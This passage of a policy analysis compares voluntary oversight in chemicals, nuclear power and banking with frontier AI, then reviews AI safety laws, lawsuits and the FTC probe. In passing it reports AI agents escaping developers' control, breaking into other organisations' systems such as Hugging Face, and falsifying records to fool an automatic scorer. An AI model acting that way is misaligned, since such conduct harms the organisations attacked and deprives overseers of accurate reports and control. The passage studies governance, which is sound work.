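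SEC chairman Christopher Cox announced the end of the programme on 26 September 2008, saying the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he explained that banks could leave whenever they liked, which weakened the SEC's position, and he attributed the Inspector General's main findings to the SEC's lack of legal authority. The programme also had little left to supervise, because Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were coming under Federal Reserve supervision.

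Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. A bank that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and risked trouble in Europe, so the SEC had more leverage than he implied. The SEC could also have finished its inspections before admitting anyone. Cox had an interest in blaming the law instead of how his agency used its powers. But compulsory supervision would not have been enough either. According to the SEC, no regulatory model for commercial or investment banks accounted for the possibility that secured lending might stop completely. A legal duty to meet the same requirements would not have reduced Bear Stearns's exposure to that risk, because the bank already met them.

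### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when promises to self-regulate change behaviour. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. For those that had committed to self-regulation, they examined how later compliance varied with the facility's past record and with what regulators were doing at the time.

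Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. One plausible reason is that a manager who promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while one who promises freely is more likely to believe in the commitment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

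The facilities that Short and Toffel studied were all subject to a law with penalties, whether or not anyone had recently threatened them. Their finding therefore does not necessarily contradict King and Lenox, who concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Short and Toffel also conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence. Their study was observational. Regulators decide which facilities to inspect and threaten, and the ones they threaten may already be less willing to regulate themselves.

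Toffel and Short found in a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution and received less attention from regulators. They found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with a more troubled history. Regulators therefore seem to have reduced their scrutiny mainly of facilities whose commitments were reliable.

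The two studies are discouraging for AI pledges. A pledge will probably have the least effect on the companies with the worst safety records, the ones the public most needs it to change. Environmental regulators also had compliance records to help them decide which facilities needed less attention. If a government looked less closely at all signatories of the White House Accord, regardless of their records, they might have less reason to honour the accord.

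### The conditions for success, applied to frontier AI

The three schemes differed in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from them which condition matters most, though their records suggest that some conditions are not enough alone.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | SEC programme | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 130–160 companies | Every US nuclear utility | Five banks under direct SEC supervision | Six signatories of the Accord, with other developers outside it |
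| Shared fate | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and liability | Exposure to the same panic | Shared political risk, but rivalry for customers |
| Inspectors with full access | No outside inspectors required | Plant visits by experienced operators | Access to the whole group, with few staff | By invitation, on terms that vary |
| Credible regulator | Pollution law, but no regulator of the codes | The NRC, which can shut a plant | No legal authority over the parent companies | No federal regulator of frontier safety |
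| Private sanction | Expulsion, never used | Reportedly, loss of insurance | None written into the programme | None established |

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, but the SEC failed even with only five banks to supervise. A scheme for a few leading companies also leaves out others, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign the Accord. INPO has a similar problem with reactor start-ups, though they at least need the NRC's permission to operate.

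AI companies are less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear operators are. A catastrophe at one developer would probably bring strict laws for all of them, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety, but a smaller failure may help that developer's rivals. When the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, customers could turn to other developers.

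King and Lenox noticed another weakness of shared reputation in the chemical industry. Pollution hurt chemical companies mostly through public opinion, whereas overfishing directly harms the fishers who share a fishing ground. The companies could therefore protect themselves by changing public opinion without cutting pollution. AI companies could do the same with well-publicised pledges. A catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else, but an executive who thinks one unlikely may worry more about bad publicity in the near term.

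METR's access at Anthropic is close to INPO's at nuclear plants, while OpenAI's evaluators have less. But the SEC's staff also had access, and they saw the trouble at Bear Stearns and did not stop it. The effect of access therefore depends on who has to act on the findings. Under the Accord, a committee of each company's own board is responsible for doing so.

The signatories have nothing like INPO's meeting of chief executives. They could create one by having an evaluator score each company's controls and present the results to all six leaders. Lawyers would have to prevent discussion of prices or release dates, and the evaluator would have to leave out trade secrets. The leaders would still see which company was behind, which might embarrass its leader.

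INPO's secrecy is harder to copy. Private reports may encourage plant staff to speak openly, and the NRC can act if a utility ignores the results. Without such a regulator, publication is one of the few ways to put pressure on an AI company, so evaluators can reasonably insist on publishing even if this makes some employees more guarded. A company that wants INPO's confidentiality should arguably have to accept a regulator like the NRC.

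The American government intervened against Anthropic in June 2026, but it does not inspect developers routinely. Short and Toffel's results support nearly the opposite approach, in which regulators pay steady attention to every company and companies make promises without an immediate threat. Anthropic made its promises to the government while its models were under export controls, and facilities in the study were less likely to keep promises made under that kind of pressure. The study is only a rough guide to how one AI company will behave, particularly one that had already asked for stronger regulation.

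Frontier AI also lacks a private sanction. Insurers might one day refuse to cover careless developers if the law made them liable for the harm they cause. The Frontier Model Forum could expel a member, but the chemical industry had that power too and did not use it. A trade body loses fees and influence when it expels a large member, so it has little reason to do so.

### Where the comparison fails

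Most of INPO's work concerned existing nuclear plants. Their owners were not racing to build a new reactor, and government regulation reduced competition between them, so a utility could teach others how to run a plant safely without losing customers to them. AI developers expect large rewards for reaching new capabilities first, and describing how they train or monitor a model may help a rival build a better one. Delay also hurts them more than it hurt utilities. The conditions that made voluntary oversight work in nuclear power might therefore not be enough for AI, even if the industry met all of them.

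The hazards are also harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants because the law required each one to report its emissions in pounds. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. California and the European Union require some AI developers to report serious safety incidents, but these reports do not give researchers a regular measurement for every company. There is no agreed unit for dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. Researchers might therefore be unable to tell if the Accord's signatories became no safer than other developers.

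Bear Stearns may be the closest parallel to frontier AI, although banks had far better data than AI companies do. The bank passed its tests because they didn't cover the way it eventually failed. Evaluators of frontier models also have to guess which failures to test for, and they have less experience to guide them because new models appear every few months. An INPO inspector can apply a lesson from one reactor for years at plants of similar design, but a reassuring result for a frontier model may not hold even for the next version, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

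## What changes where legal duties exist

King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care because thousands of chemical plants had stayed outside it. Frontier AI has no such comparison group. Companies sell much the same models everywhere, so a framework a developer writes to satisfy California also applies to users in states with no frontier AI law. The effect of these laws is therefore hard to measure, but their texts and the first attempts at enforcement give some idea of what a legal duty adds to a promise.

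### Four laws on frontier models

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Who receives or can demand information | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
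| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can investigate | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
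| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; undergo a yearly outside audit | The emergency management agency and the attorney general receive incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

In early December 2026, only the European and Californian laws are in force. The Illinois law doesn't require developers to have a framework or an audit until January 2028, even though the law starts earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

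The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of their voluntary commitments. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require large developers to write their own rules and follow them. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Illinois goes furthest of the three states because it requires a yearly audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

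The European system also includes a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48 (2026). The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, so a company that abandoned the Code would have to prove its compliance in some other way, while one that abandoned the White House Accord would have no such duty.

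### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding

SB 53 legally requires what sixteen companies promised in Seoul. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that doesn't follow its framework is therefore violating the law, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

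The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It can still change the framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could lawfully withdraw its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, if it explained why.

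Other duties address gaps in the voluntary system. A large developer must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then check whether a redaction was justified, which readers of METR's reports cannot do.

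The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. But the statute requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company could write that it uses outside assessors where appropriate, decide that they are never appropriate, and arguably still comply.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

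The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as High for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that the framework required at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods.

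OpenAI said its tests had not shown this ability, but conceded it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Whoever was right, the framework's wording gave OpenAI a defence that a precise threshold would not have.

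It is much less clear that the law causes companies to write vaguely. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, and many companies' frameworks were already vague before anyone could fine them for breaking one. Anthropic loosened its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but cited competition as its reason. A study comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 might detect an effect. For now, the evidence consists of a plausible incentive and one dispute in which vague wording helped.

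The fines are also small for the largest companies. A hypothetical company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine would cost it $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. In the single-round game with a fine, the penalty had to be at least the gain from haste divided by the chance of detection. If releasing a model early were worth $50 million and the authorities had a 25% chance of catching the breach, the fine would have to be at least $200 million. The EU's maximum is high enough, but California would have to prove 200 separate violations to reach that amount.

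Illinois's audits might make it harder for developers to use vague frameworks to avoid scrutiny, because an auditor would have to decide what each promise means. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move beyond relying on developers' own documents. But the developer hires the auditor, and this arrangement failed in Gujarat. Illinois will need another way to ensure that auditors report honestly.

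California has started to regulate auditors with its September 2026 law on audit standards. AB 1405, introduced there in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. SB 813, introduced the same year, would as first written have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

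### Which incidents California's rule covers

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents quickly, but it defines them narrowly. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the statute reserves that term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property in a single incident.

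The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach caused no known deaths or injuries. The only other possible ground for reporting them is a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records, but they seem to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the clause excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued that neither case was reportable.

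Even a report made on time might not have helped Services Australia. Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, and the reporting rule does not require the developer to tell the victim. From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries, which should give researchers a rough count of incidents but won't help an affected organisation repair a server.

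### Enforcement by the European Commission

Before its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission also depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. At that stage, good relations with developers had achieved more than a law without enforcement. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal power over developers, had already tested Mythos.

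The Commission's powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and one to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Each request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

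On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said both companies had reported incidents under the Act, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen thought companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

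The legal duty therefore produced reports, but they were incomplete. It has also given the Commission a right to ask follow-up questions, which METR lacked when OpenAI set the limits of its investigation. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that inadequate safeguards could bring the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. But in November Virkkunen was still describing formal investigations as a possible next step, so nobody has yet seen how the Commission uses its stronger powers.

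### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Neither of the suit's two claims depends on a special law for AI. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

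Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* makes clear that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of leaving detailed questions unanswered. No court has ruled on these allegations.

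OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards in a statement to the Associated Press for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also denied stonewalling, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

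California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. More importantly, the state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to order safer testing.

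Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said a judge could order better monitoring of agents. He also thought discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account might cover why OpenAI's staff let the test run in June, a question METR's investigation could not examine. But the evidence may never become public if the parties settle first, as Myrow (2026) warns in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

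### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

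The marketing material matters because a company can deceive customers by claiming safeguards it doesn't have. Consumer law can thus give some force to a promise that no statute requires. But companies may respond by promising less, and consumer law offers little help against a company that openly says it takes few precautions. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

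### Negligence and the limits of compensation

Consumer law covers what companies say and how they treat the public, while a negligence claim requires an injured person to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. On 1 June 2026, Florida used both when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability (which requires no proof of carelessness) and public nuisance among the claims.

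Courts often look to an industry's usual practice, but they don't have to accept a low standard just because everyone follows it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt available equipment. An AI developer couldn't count on winning a lawsuit merely because its rivals also skipped a test.

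Under Hand's later test for reasonable care, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $5 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected $10 billion in harm, so a careful company would pay for it.

A company with $100 billion in assets may not take the precaution. It can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $1 billion, and it saves $4 billion by going without. This is true even if courts never make a mistake. Negligence law therefore deters companies least where systemic risk is greatest, and compensation after an epidemic can't undo the deaths.

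Victims of smaller harms may also choose not to sue. Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and Nvidia then agreed to buy it. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI instead in late September under the Unfair Competition Law, relying on a state law against hacking. The group did not claim to be a victim of an AI hack. It argues that it can sue anyway and wants a court order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's computers, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The hacking law prohibits intentional access, so a court may have to decide whose intention counts when no human told the AI to gain access. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

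### Insurance

An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents has reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they are weak. This depends partly on the law, because a developer that doesn't expect to be liable has little reason to buy cover, and one that can operate uninsured can refuse an insurer's conditions. The Price-Anderson Act makes it harder for nuclear operators to avoid liability or operate uninsured.

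Insurers also limit what they will pay, so losses above the limit would still fall on the public. They would struggle to set a fair price, because they have decades of data on factory fires but no comparable record of disasters caused by frontier models. Insurance seems better suited to intrusions like the one at Hugging Face than to an engineered epidemic.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

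Employees may know about a danger long before any court or insurer does, as the dismissed warnings at OpenAI suggest. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois's law also creates protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

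Outside evaluators are not on California's list of recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures. An employee who gave METR the same information would have to rely on other laws for protection, and would be safer going to the attorney general first. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals makes this gap more important. Legislators could close it by adding accredited auditors to the list.

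### The case against mandates

Opponents of binding rules argue that such rules age quickly, and California's experience partly supports this. Legislators wrote SB 53's definition of a critical incident in 2025, and within a year AI agents were breaking into other organisations' systems in ways the definition barely covers. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review other definitions every year, such as that of a frontier model, but the department can only recommend changes. The European Commission can adjust the EU's computing threshold itself, which is faster but gives officials more discretion.

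Regulators may also lack the expertise to use their powers well. The Commission takes advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, yet it had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for basic facts months after the first incidents. Requiring outside audits, as Illinois does, can bring in expertise, but few people know how to examine a frontier developer.

The cost to small developers is a weaker objection to the state laws, because nearly all the serious duties in those laws start at $500 million in yearly revenue. The objection is stronger in Europe, where a start-up that trained a model with enough computing power would face the same systemic-risk duties as Google. Estimates of what a yearly audit costs will be mostly guesswork until developers pay for the first ones in Illinois. The theoretical danger that weak rules can make products less safe also seems smaller here, because Laufer and colleagues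 found it in cases where a rule binds only the firms that adapt a model, and all four laws bind the original developers.

Opponents also say that strict rules drive development elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, while SB 53 was in force. This light law has evidently not deterred investors. The figure doesn't settle the argument, though, because a stricter law might deter them, and investment might have been even higher without SB 53.

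A law also can't stop a developer that does no business in the place that passed it. It can apply to foreign companies that want to sell there, and the Commission sent requests for information to Chinese companies as well as American ones. Large markets therefore have more influence than their own AI industries would suggest. But a developer could avoid European law altogether by giving up the European market, or by training a dangerous model only for internal use abroad.

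### State laws and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration particularly objects to a patchwork of state rules. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states with them, arguing that a single national framework would help the country compete with China. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that governors and members of both parties objected. On frontier safety, the differences between state laws are less of a burden than "patchwork" suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, although incident-reporting deadlines vary from 72 hours to 15 days.

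A federal law could replace the state laws with stricter rules or with very few. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, enough to matter even to the hypothetical company with $40 billion in revenue.

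Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

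The bill had not become law by the start of December, and Trahan was rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. They will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need some Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.
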